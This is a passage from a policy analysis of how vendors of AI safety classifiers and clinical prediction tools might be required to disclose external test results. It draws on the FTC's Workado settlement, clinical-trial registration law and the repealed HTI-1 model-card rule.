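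The 98% figure was a good internal result that Workado presented as an external one. It came from held-out abstracts much like the training data, but customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, possibly from AI programs that weren't used in training. The figure itself was nearly accurate, but Workado made it misleading by applying it to kinds of text on which nobody had measured 98%.

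The students were more open, but the weakness isn't easy to find in their description of the models. For the academic detectors, the description gives results only on abstracts and links to another site for further metrics. It also lists a related model, trained partly on Wikipedia introductions, that would have fitted Workado's advertising somewhat better than the one the company used.

### Deception and evidence

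Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three conditions:

1. The seller says something, does something or leaves something out in a way that is likely to mislead.
2. Customers who act reasonably would be misled. If the seller addresses a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
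3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers buy or do.

The FTC presumes that both express claims and information about whether a product works are material. It does not have to show that the seller intended to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. The 98% claim easily meets these conditions, because a marketer who read it would reasonably expect that accuracy on marketing text.

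A second rule, from the FTC's policy on advertising substantiation, is that a seller must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it, because making the claim implies that the seller has grounds for it. A company that advertises first and tests later has broken the law even if the test supports the claim, although the FTC may decide not to pursue it. The FTC alleged that Workado's claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so it did not need to establish the detector's true accuracy.

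How much evidence a seller needs depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm a false claim could do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of testing and what experts consider reasonable. A seller who claims that tests prove something must have those tests. For a guard model meant to keep people from getting instructions for weapons, these factors point to a demanding standard, since a false claim could be dangerous and running more prompts costs little.

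The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 requires "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated it objectively, and their profession must generally accept it as yielding accurate results. If experts would expect scientific evidence, the seller must have it. As in the Evolv order, the evidence must also be sufficient when considered with all other relevant and reliable evidence, so Workado could not rely on the 98% figure and ignore the 74.5% one.

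The definition sets no minimum sample size and does not mention external data. But the order also requires Workado to keep documents explaining how it avoided overlap between training and test data, and why the test data suit the product's expected uses. A company that had only the students' results on abstracts would struggle to give the second explanation.

### The terms of the order

Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the order, it must:

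- make no claim about how well any product detects AI-generated content unless the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence each time it makes it;
- keep that evidence, including the test data, the methods and the statistical analysis;
- keep any test in its possession that contradicts or qualifies a claim, for five years after it last makes the claim;
- e-mail its subscribers a notice about the settlement, in the FTC's wording;
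- report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years.

The order normally lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost Workado up to $53,088. The order imposes no fine or refund for the original advertising. The notice to customers says that, according to the FTC, Workado had no proof of 98% accuracy, but it omits the 74.5% and 53.2% figures.

CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* interprets the first term as requiring Workado to repeat its tests every time it makes a claim. But the order requires timely evidence, not a new test for each claim, so an old test might still be enough until new language models or new kinds of text made it irrelevant.

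The FTC apparently considered requiring Workado to post a description of its supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes this term. Neither the April version of the order (the FTC's *Decision and Order*, 2025) nor the final version contains it, although both still refer to a provision on a "Public Statement". The FTC may have dropped the term late in the drafting, but its documents do not explain the mismatch. The term would have covered only the evidence that supported a claim.

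EPIC asked the FTC to require independent testing before Workado made any more claims. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another advocacy group, asked for the same and also wanted Workado to publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined both requests, saying the order already addressed the alleged conduct. It approved the order 3-0.

Workado therefore has to keep a bad external result and give it to the FTC within ten days if asked. Customers have no right to see it, and Workado can avoid the question by making no claims about accuracy.

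### When leaving out a failure is deceptive

The FTC wrote in its 1983 statement, "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." An omission is deceptive when customers need the missing information to avoid being misled by what the seller has said or done.

The FTC's *International Harvester Co* (1984) explains when a seller's silence is deceptive. The company's petrol tractors could eject hot fuel through a loosened cap, sometimes causing serious fires, and it knew this for many years before it adequately warned customers. The Commission distinguished three kinds of silence. A half-truth can be deceptive, as when a seller advertises a remedy for tiredness without mentioning that it does not help in most cases. Silence can also be deceptive if the sale itself implies something false, such as that the product is reasonably fit for its purpose.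 The Commission's example was a new car that could not exceed 35 miles per hour. If the seller has said nothing on a subject and the circumstances imply nothing about it, the silence is a pure omission, which the FTC does not treat as deceptive.

The vendor in the worked example knew that its guard caught 95% of harmful prompts internally and 70% externally. The table applies the FTC's policy to several things the vendor might publish, but the results are predictions rather than FTC rulings.

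| What the vendor publishes | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "Catches 95% of harmful prompts" | Deceptive, because buyers will expect this on their own traffic and the vendor knows of contrary evidence |
| The same headline, with the source of the test data in small print | Probably deceptive, because reasonable readers may see only the headline |
| "95% on our internal test; results elsewhere may be lower", in equally large type | Uncertain, because the vendor already knows that they were lower |
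| No performance figure at all | Probably lawful, unless the guard is so poor that it is unfit for sale |

A true internal figure is therefore deceptive when reasonable buyers would take it as a prediction of how the product will perform for them and the omitted result would change their minds. The FTC presumes that the omitted result is material if the vendor knew, or should have known, that an ordinary buyer would need it to evaluate the product.

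The FTC had two reasons for exempting pure omissions. Customers can be mistaken about countless things, so a duty to correct every mistake would fill advertisements with disclaimers. Silence also does not generally reflect a deliberate choice. Neither reason has much force when a vendor has run an external test and seen the guard fail, because the vendor has one specific figure and has decided not to publish it. The exemption may still protect that vendor if it makes no claim about performance.

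Such silence could still be unfair, which is a separate offence under Section 5, if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits of the practice do not outweigh. The FTC's rule on home insulation is a useful precedent. It specifies how sellers must test insulation and requires them to disclose the result in advertising. The FTC based this general duty on unfairness because buyers had no standard measure for comparing products. Buyers of guard models have much the same problem, but attacks change far faster than insulation does, so an official test would need regular replacement.

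### Business buyers, free models and research papers

Most buyers of guard models are companies, but they are probably still protected, since many of Workado's customers were marketers and the FTC called them consumers. However, the agency takes a specialist audience's knowledge into account, as it would for drug advertisements aimed at doctors. A security engineer might be expected to know that "held-out accuracy" is an internal result, but could not know that the vendor had also run an external test and obtained 70%.

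Free, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are a harder case. The FTC charged the company that sold the detector, not the students who gave the model away. A company that builds a product on a free guard is therefore responsible for its own advertising, even if it copies the figure from the model card. A large company that releases a free guard to attract paying customers is acting more commercially than the two students were, but the Workado case does not settle whether that company's model card counts as advertising.

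Scores that appear only in a research paper are even further from advertising, particularly if the researchers sell nothing. But a vendor that repeats such a score on a sales page needs evidence that the score applies to the product and use it is selling. Buyers learn much of what they know about guards from model cards and papers, so a rule limited to sales claims would miss many of the internal results that influence them.

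### Whether this law is enough

The case for relying on existing law is that it places almost no burden on a vendor until the vendor makes a claim it cannot support. Nobody has to maintain a registry or agree on an official test, and small developers can release imperfect models without filling in new forms. The law requires more evidence when the possible harm is greater. Penalising false claims also helps honest competitors, as the FTC said when it announced the Workado case.

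Under the substantiation rule, a vendor that advertises performance without a relevant test breaks the law, so the rule does not reward vendors for avoiding tests. The FTC's treatment of headlines and small print also addresses prominence. The main gap is that a vendor can keep its failures private as long as it makes no unsupported claims.

Critics can reply that the law acts late. An advertisement that the FTC captured in October 2023 already claimed 98% accuracy, and the final order came nearly two years later, about 14 months after Workado had stopped making the claim. By then, paying subscribers had used the detector without knowing about the 53.2% result. The order also took no money from Workado, and the penalties apply only to later violations.

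The FTC also had unusually convenient evidence, because the model's developers had tested it on other kinds of text and published the results. As EPIC pointed out, the average customer has no way to test such claims. The FTC can in principle act without an outside test, by asking the seller for its evidence and finding it inadequate, but it has to choose which of many advertised figures to question, and a published failure gives it a reason to choose one. A vendor with a large, well-run internal test would also be harder to challenge than one that had tested nothing.

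This law is a good remedy for misleading claims but a poor way to find out which safety classifiers fail. It would work better alongside a duty to disclose external test results, because the FTC and competitors could then compare those results with the advertising.

### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC is now investigating much larger companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), summarising reports by CBS News and ABC News, says the agency opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. The agency also planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) notes that technology leaders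 had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for evidence, Curi reported for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), a person familiar with the matter told Axios that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The same person said the agency planned to make top AI executives testify about their products and to send demands to third-party AI organisations later.

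These reports describe an investigation that has made no finding against any company, and they do not identify a safety claim that the FTC considers misleading. But by asking for both safeguard records and marketing materials, the agency could compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. It could also obtain tests that the companies never published, which no outside researcher can do. However, under its own policy, the FTC seldom discloses investigations of advertising evidence before they are complete, so buyers may not learn of any failed test for some time, if at all.

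## Registration and compulsory results for clinical trials

The FTC can demand a company's unpublished tests, but only in an investigation. US law goes further for many clinical trials by requiring researchers to register the trial at about the time it starts and post the results whatever they show. Such rules have existed in medicine for about twenty years, so they offer the best evidence of how a similar duty might work for safety classifiers.

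### Antidepressant trials that never reached a journal

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including the failures. The FDA's files can therefore reveal trials that no journal published. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared these files with the journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the counts:

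| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as positive anyway | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered 51% of the 74 trials positive. The published results also overstated the drugs' average benefit by about a third.

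Knowing how many trials were missing would not have revealed the true share of positive trials. A reader who knew that 23 of the 74 were unpublished could have calculated that between 65% and 96% were positive, depending on the missing results. The true share was below that range because 11 negative trials had been published as positive. Researchers can make a negative trial look positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or by presenting a secondary outcome as the main one. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* counts ten such cases in a larger set of 105 trials that includes these 74, so it evidently used slightly different criteria.

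### How registration works

A trial register addresses both problems. Before the first patient enrols, the researchers create a public entry that describes the trial and names its primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. The register gives the trial a unique number, which should appear in every paper about it. Anyone can then see if the trial's results never appear or if a paper replaces the registered outcome with a different one.

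The United States opened such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. Pressure grew in 2004, when GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes the case. That year, a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that they would refuse to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. When the policy took effect in 2005, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months, according to an update of the antidepressant study (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022).

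A 2007 law made it compulsory to register most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage and to report their results. Under a rule that took effect in January 2017, the party responsible for a trial must post tables of results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, with limited exceptions. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that in February 2020 a federal court extended this requirement to trials from 2007 to 2017. Researchers can meet the requirement without publishing in a journal, which matters because journals have often preferred positive results.

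Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) describes the penalties for missing results. The FDA first sends a pre-notice and waits 30 days. If the results are still missing, it publishes a notice of noncompliance and allows another 30 days. After that it can seek a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for each further day. A year's delay at that stage could bring fines of about $3.65 million.

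### Changes in published results

The 2022 update covered 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA considered 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of those accurately. Journals accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. Companies left six unpublished and combined two into a single paper, which used a different method for handling dropouts and reached a positive result. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit half as much as the older drugs', and the exaggeration disappeared in an analysis restricted to the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

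Fifteen trials are too few for a precise figure, since 47% of 15 is compatible with anything from about 25% to 70%. But the list of trials in the update also shows which ones had a number in a public register, and the contrast is striking:

| Negative trials of the newer drugs | Reported accurately | Reported as positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
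| Without one (7) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

This doesn't prove that registration caused the results to be published. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone. Journals also required registration, so a company that already meant to publish had a reason to register, and a registration number may reflect that intention rather than cause it. Both trials in the combined paper had registration numbers, so registration alone does not prevent misleading reports.

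The 2017 rule can't have caused the improvement, because the FDA had approved all four drugs before the rule existed. Turner and colleagues think the earlier policies played a major role, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have led to much of the improvement without those policies.

The change was larger in large heart trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 expensive trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The obvious explanation is that researchers who had to name their primary outcome in advance could no longer pick a flattering one afterwards. Since all 55 trials were published, the difference can't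 be due to failed trials going unpublished.

The change is much too large to be due to chance, but other things changed at the same time. Heart patients in later trials were probably already taking effective drugs, so a new treatment could add less benefit, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations from the effect of registration, which may have been real but much smaller than 49 percentage points.

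Registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked 323 published trials against the registers. Only 147 had an entry that predated the end of the trial and clearly stated the primary outcome. In 46 of those (31%), the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result. The switching was visible in the registers, but editors and reviewers had evidently either not compared the papers with the entries or accepted the differences.

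### Missing results and missing fines

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. Researchers had posted results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. More recent figures are better. The FDA (2026) estimates that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law have no results on the register, while an independent tracker puts the figure at 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026). Part of the improvement since 2020 may come from results posted late. Late posting still seems common. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit among studies linked to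 drugs approved from 2016 to 2024.

The FDA has hardly used its powers. In April 2026, Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices sent since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, 2026). A May copy of the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list listed no fines. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate from the beginning of the decade that the government could have collected more than $5 billion.

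In March 2026 the FDA e-mailed reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. TranspariMED, a campaign group that had suggested this approach, expects hundreds of missing results to appear, because similar reminders worked in Europe. It also quotes two sceptical academics, one of whom wants the FDA to start imposing fines. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

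One reason for the inaction is that Congress wrote the law in a way that requires FDA staff to study each trial's file to decide whether the law covers it. This is also why the two estimates of missing results differ. Another reason is that many of the offenders are not hiding anything. Wicks and Clissold say that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff who have left and sponsors that no longer exist, although the FDA's commissioner at the time accused companies of suppressing bad results. A fine would do little when the sponsor no longer exists.

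A comparison with British universities suggests that a duty to report results might achieve something even if nobody enforces it. In October 2020, about nine in ten of the completed trials that thirty of these universities had listed on ClinicalTrials.gov had no results there, and the American law covered almost none of them. The comparison is rough, because some of those trials had probably reported their results elsewhere, and universities have a worse record than companies. In France, for example, researchers posted results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021 but only 21% of public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). European law also requires results within a year and allows fines, so the legal duty alone did not help much there.

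### What a register of classifier tests could copy

The trial register is most useful because it lets outsiders count missing results. The FDA does not publicly track compliance, so researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute do. Their *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists overdue trials, ranks the sponsors and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. The researchers can do this without access to company files because each trial has a public entry with a number and a completion date.

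An entry for a guard model would need the same details as the plan for a generalization gate, plus the date the result is due. The pass mark could be optional. The vendor would have to print the test's registration number wherever it advertised a score. A buyer who looked up the number for an advertised score of 95% could then see, for example, that the vendor had registered three other tests of the same guard, that the guard caught 70% of attacks in one, and that the result of another was four months late.

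Someone also has to refuse unregistered results, as the journals did in 2005. That policy worked quickly because researchers need publications. Large companies and government purchasing offices could put similar pressure on vendors of guard models, who need customers, by ignoring any score without a test number. These buyers would also have to check the entries, since Turner and colleagues report that many journals that officially support the policy still publish trials registered late or not at all.

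The rules on which tests count should be much simpler than those in the American law. Developers test a classifier thousands of times while building it, and a register of all those runs would be useless, so they should be exempt, as the earliest trials of a drug are under the law. A workable rule might cover every external test that a vendor cites in public and every test that an outside laboratory runs on a finished product. The result of every registered test should be due without exception, so that nobody has to study a file to tell whether it is late.

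Even a well-run register would not catch a vendor that tests a guard model in secret, looks at the result and then registers the test as new. The vendor can do this in a few minutes, and the register would show no gap because the failed runs were never entered. A company can't easily do the same with a drug trial, which takes years and involves patients, doctors, ethics committees and suppliers. Preventing secret test runs of guard models requires an outside party to hold the test data, as with a generalization gate.

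If that party also runs the test, though, the short running time becomes an advantage. The sponsor of a drug trial usually has the data and has to prepare the results, so everyone else must wait for it to comply. A laboratory that tests a guard has the score as soon as the run ends and could post it directly, even if the vendor objected, had lost the responsible employee or had gone out of business. The laboratory would not need a year to report, though it might withhold details of the attacks while the vendor fixed the weakness.

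Automatic posting would matter most for small and academic developers. University researchers gain little professionally from posting a failed trial, and the developers of a free guard model may have as little reason to return to a register after the project ends. Large vendors could afford staff to keep their entries up to date, but they could also lose more sales from a bad result.

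## The US rule on disclosing validation of clinical software, and its repeal

An American rule known as HTI-1 required vendors to show validation results for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, inside the software that hospitals already used, rather than in a public register like those for clinical trials. Internal results and any known external ones had to appear in the same place. The requirement began in January 2025, and the government is due to remove it on 28 December 2026.

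The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that runs a certification programme for electronic health-record software. According to ONC's guide for vendors, *Decision support interventions* (2024), the rule covered tools that use "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data" to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. For each tool, certified software needed 31 fields of information, which the rule calls source attributes and ONC later called AI model cards.

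### What vendors had to disclose

Many of the fields described the tool itself, such as who developed and funded it, which patients it was meant for and what data the developer had used to train it. These were the main fields on performance:

| Subject | The rule's wording | If the vendor had no result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal performance | Validity in "test data derived from the same source as the initial training data" | Could enter "Unknown", but only after a proper search |
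| External performance | Validity in "data external to or from a different source than the initial training data" | Could mark it as not available |
| Local performance | "Validity of intervention in local data" | Could mark it as not available |
| External validation process | Where it took place, how, on which patients, and the "party that conducted the external testing" | Could mark it as not available |
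| Effect on patients | References to studies of "morbidity, mortality, length of stay, or other outcomes" | Could mark it as not available |

Parallel fields covered the tool's fairness in internal, external and local data.

ONC did not prescribe a measure of validity or a layout. A vendor could therefore give an AUROC for the internal test and a sensitivity for the external one, which would have kept readers from calculating the drop in performance. The rule also didn't say how many external results to list. Vendors had to keep the information "complete and up-to-date", which ought to mean listing bad results as well as good ones, but a vendor with one of each might have argued that it could list only the good one.

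The duty to disclose fell only on vendors of certified health record software, and only for the tools they supplied with it. These tools included another company's tool if the vendor offered it as part of its own product. The duty did not cover tools that a hospital built itself or bought separately, although the software had to provide fields where the hospital could enter the same information. Vendors decided for themselves whether a tool met the definition.

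Vendors had to show the information to "a limited set of identified users", and ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains that each hospital could decide whom to include. The public was entitled only to a summary of how the vendor managed risks, so researchers and patients had no right to see the external results. A hospital considering a switch to another vendor's record system had no right to see them either, because it was not yet a user. The model cards were more useful to a hospital deciding whether to switch on a tool in software it already had.

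Hospitals could edit the fields, for example to add results from their own patients. But in its guide, ONC did not ask them to share these results, so one hospital could find that a tool worked badly without other customers hearing about it.

### When nobody had run an external test

HTI-1 did not require external testing. Vendors could mark 11 of the 31 fields as not available, including every field on external validation and on performance in external or local data. They sometimes had good reason to, since some tools use old formulas from the medical literature, such as the APACHE IV score for severity of illness, and a vendor may have no access to the data behind them.

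A vendor that knew of an external result had to include it. ONC's explainer says vendors were responsible for updating these fields if the information "is generated or becomes available with their knowledge". On that reading, a vendor that knew its sepsis model had failed a published external test could not have claimed that no result was available. In terms of the three duties set out at the start, HTI-1 required vendors to disclose known results, though only to customers, and did not require them to test.

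A duty of this kind gives vendors an incentive to avoid external tests, and the cards could strengthen that incentive. A hospital employee might compare two tools that each catch 90% of cases in internal tests. If the external field shows 65% for one and "not available" for the other, the employee may well prefer the tool with no external result.

A sceptical reader would distrust missing information but could not tell why it was missing. Nobody might have tested the tool, the vendor might have lost the records, or someone else might have tested it without telling the vendor. ONC made this worse with inconsistent instructions. The regulation required the software to indicate when information was not available, but the explainer said that vendors could also leave these fields blank.

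### How certification made the duty enforceable

Certification was voluntary, but few vendors that sold to hospitals could do without it. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), a presentation on the proposed rule, notes that the federal payment policy for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, refers to the agency's definition of a basic record system. From January 2025, software had to support the source attributes to meet that definition. In a letter opposing the repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2022 report to Congress, which found that nearly all non-federal acute-care hospitals and about three quarters of office-based doctors used certified software.

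ONC could therefore reach most of the hospital market through one condition of certification, without having to prove that any advertisement was deceptive. Vendors also had to keep reviewing the information after certification and update it when necessary. This is an advantage over consumer law, which normally applies after a company has made a misleading claim.

ONC's programme certified the health record software, not the predictive tools in it. The rule set no minimum performance, so certified software could include a tool that was barely better than chance, as long as the tool's card met the requirements. Certification also showed only that the software could display a validation result, not that the result was correct.

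### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven, Healthcare Dive reported. One of the revisions would end the model-card requirement. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* (Landi, 2026) reports that it removed only 14 criteria. But it still dropped the model-card requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

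According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office, the rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October and takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of health record software, welcomed the rule in a statement that did not mention model cards.

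ONC made a serious case for repeal in passages of the proposal that California's letter quotes. The agency said that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the information, and that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, entered or changed a single source attribute. It had also found no published research showing that the requirement had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. A disclosure that nobody reads protects no patients, but vendors still have to pay people to write and update it.

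The duty also did not apply to technology companies selling similar tools outside the certification programme, and record vendors complained about this. A hospital might even prefer those companies' tools because they came with no awkward disclosures.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the final rule, summarises two further reasons for the repeal: the compliance burden discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. In the text of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it also expects lower barriers to certification to bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice.

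### Whether anyone read the model cards

A large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that ONC was considering the wrong readers. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study a validation table, they said, but the committees that handle procurement, AI governance and patient safety do, and their decisions affect every patient the hospital later uses the tool on.

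This is a good reply to the point about busy clinicians. Imagine a hospital with 4,000 users, ten of whom sit on its AI committee. If all ten read every card and nobody else reads any, only 0.25% of users have opened one, yet the cards have served their purpose. ONC had itself encouraged the mistaken expectation that clinicians would read the cards themselves. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged them to ask their managers and software vendors to "show me the source attributes!"

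But ONC's remark about the lack of evidence covered administrators too, and its critics did not really answer that part. California's letter relies on three kinds of evidence:

- An inquiry into healthcare algorithms that the state's attorney general opened in August 2022. Many of the hospitals that responded relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and they generally had little insight into how the models worked.
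- A survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important.
- The coalition's own model cards, which it has introduced in 36 health systems.

All this is evidence that people want the information, but it doesn't show that they used the cards HTI-1 required. The inquiry began more than two years before the duty did, and the survey respondents belonged to an organisation that promotes responsible AI. Calling transparency important also takes no effort. The 36 health systems are better evidence because they took part in a scheme outside the federal rule, although the letter doesn't explain how they used the cards. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the healthcare sector asked HHS for help evaluating AI tools only four months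 before the department finalised the repeal.

ONC's evidence is just as weak. The duty had been in force for less than a year when ONC made its proposal. Certified software had to let users read, enter and change the attributes, and had to show which were missing, but the guide did not require anyone to count how often users opened them. Vendors had to provide a way to collect users' feedback only for simpler alerts that follow clinical guidelines, not for predictive tools. Any record of who had read the cards would have been in the logs of hospitals and vendors. We should therefore expect a lack of public evidence whether or not committees were reading them.

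There is also little public evidence on whether the disclosures were complete or honest. Neither the reasons California quotes from ONC nor California's reply cites an audit. ONC could have sampled 100 cards, counted how many gave an external result and compared those results with published studies. If nearly all the external fields had been empty, its case for repeal would have been much stronger, though critics could have cited the same finding as a reason to require testing.

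### Costs and other regulators

The government expects HTI-5 to save about $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, starting in 2027, at a discount rate of 7%. The value of a permanent yearly saving is roughly the saving divided by the discount rate:

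$108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion.

This figure covers the entire rule, including all 14 removed criteria and seven revised ones. The model cards belonged to only one of the revised criteria, so the figure is not an estimate of their cost.

Disclosing external results was probably among the less expensive parts of the duty, because a vendor only had to write down the results it knew about and keep them current, and did not have to run a test. Describing the training data, documenting fairness and running a risk-management programme for every tool would have taken more work. ONC could have answered much of the objection about cost by keeping the eight fields on external validation and on external and local performance, and dropping the rest.

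Repeal may also shift some of the burden to hospitals. Under the federal nondiscrimination rule, healthcare providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability. California argues that this will be much harder without model cards, since the vendor has the information hospitals need to comply.

The other regulators do not fully replace HTI-1 either. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The review of 903 devices found that even for AI devices the FDA has authorised, the public documents often omit basic accuracy figures. The nondiscrimination rule addresses unequal treatment, and a sepsis alert that misses half the cases in every group of patients does not treat any group worse than another.

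The objection that the rule burdened some vendors more than others is harder to dismiss. California replies that ONC should not lower its standards to match those of unregulated companies, and that certification influences the whole industry. This supports extending the duty more than keeping it as it was, but ONC's programme covers only vendors that seek certification. A similar rule for cloud companies that supply guard models with their language models would have the same gap, because it would cover the built-in guard but not a competing one that the customer downloads.

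### Designing a similar duty for safety classifiers

A regulator should decide who the disclosure is for before deciding which fields to require. For a guard model, the most important reader is probably the engineer or purchasing team choosing between products, who needs the information before the sale. They need the internal and external results in the same measures, at the same operating threshold, with the false-positive rate beside the catch rate. A longer card can follow, but readers can easily overlook the field that matters when all 31 are given equal rank.

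The regulator also has to decide what a missing test should look like. "Not available" covers too many situations, so a vendor could instead have to choose one of these entries for each kind of external data:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Tested | Every result the vendor knows of follows, with dates and versions |
| Not tested | The vendor has run no such test and knows of none |
| Tested by others, result not seen | The vendor names the tester |
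| Result withheld | The vendor gives the reason, and the regulator receives the result |

The "not tested" entry should appear where the external figure would go, in the same type size. "Not tested" beside a 95% catch rate is harder to overlook than an empty box, though it would not force anyone to test. It is also a specific statement, so a vendor that wrote it while holding a bad result would be lying. Buyers could treat "not tested" as a failure when the guard is meant for a dangerous use.

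Finally, the regulator has to collect evidence of use from the start, because it will need that evidence if it later wants to defend the duty. The software or website that displays the results can count how many organisations open them. A yearly survey could ask buyers whether an external result changed which product they chose, what threshold they set or how many reviewers they hired, and an auditor could check a sample of entries against the vendor's records. The regulator could also set a review date and the criteria for keeping each field in advance. It could then remove fields that no buyer had used after three years and keep the useful ones.

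### Purchase contracts as a replacement

From 28 December, hospitals that want this information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require the information again with every model update.

Contracts have some advantages over HTI-1. A buyer can apply the same terms to every seller, certified or not, which removes the uneven burden. The buyer can name the measure and the type of external data it wants, ask for the results before it pays, and refuse to sign if they are poor. If the seller conceals a result it promised to disclose, the buyer may be able to sue or cancel without waiting for a regulator. A company buying a guard model can do all this now.

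The drawback is that a small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power of a large hospital group and have to accept the vendor's standard terms. The hospitals in California's inquiry could already use contracts, yet many still reported that vendors kept important information behind "proprietary walls". Separate negotiations could also cost vendors more than a single federal form if every customer asks for something slightly different. A shared template would help with both problems, and the Coalition for Health AI's cards could serve as one for hospitals.

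Contracts also tend to keep results private. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, but did not announce the demands. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned of these problems only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

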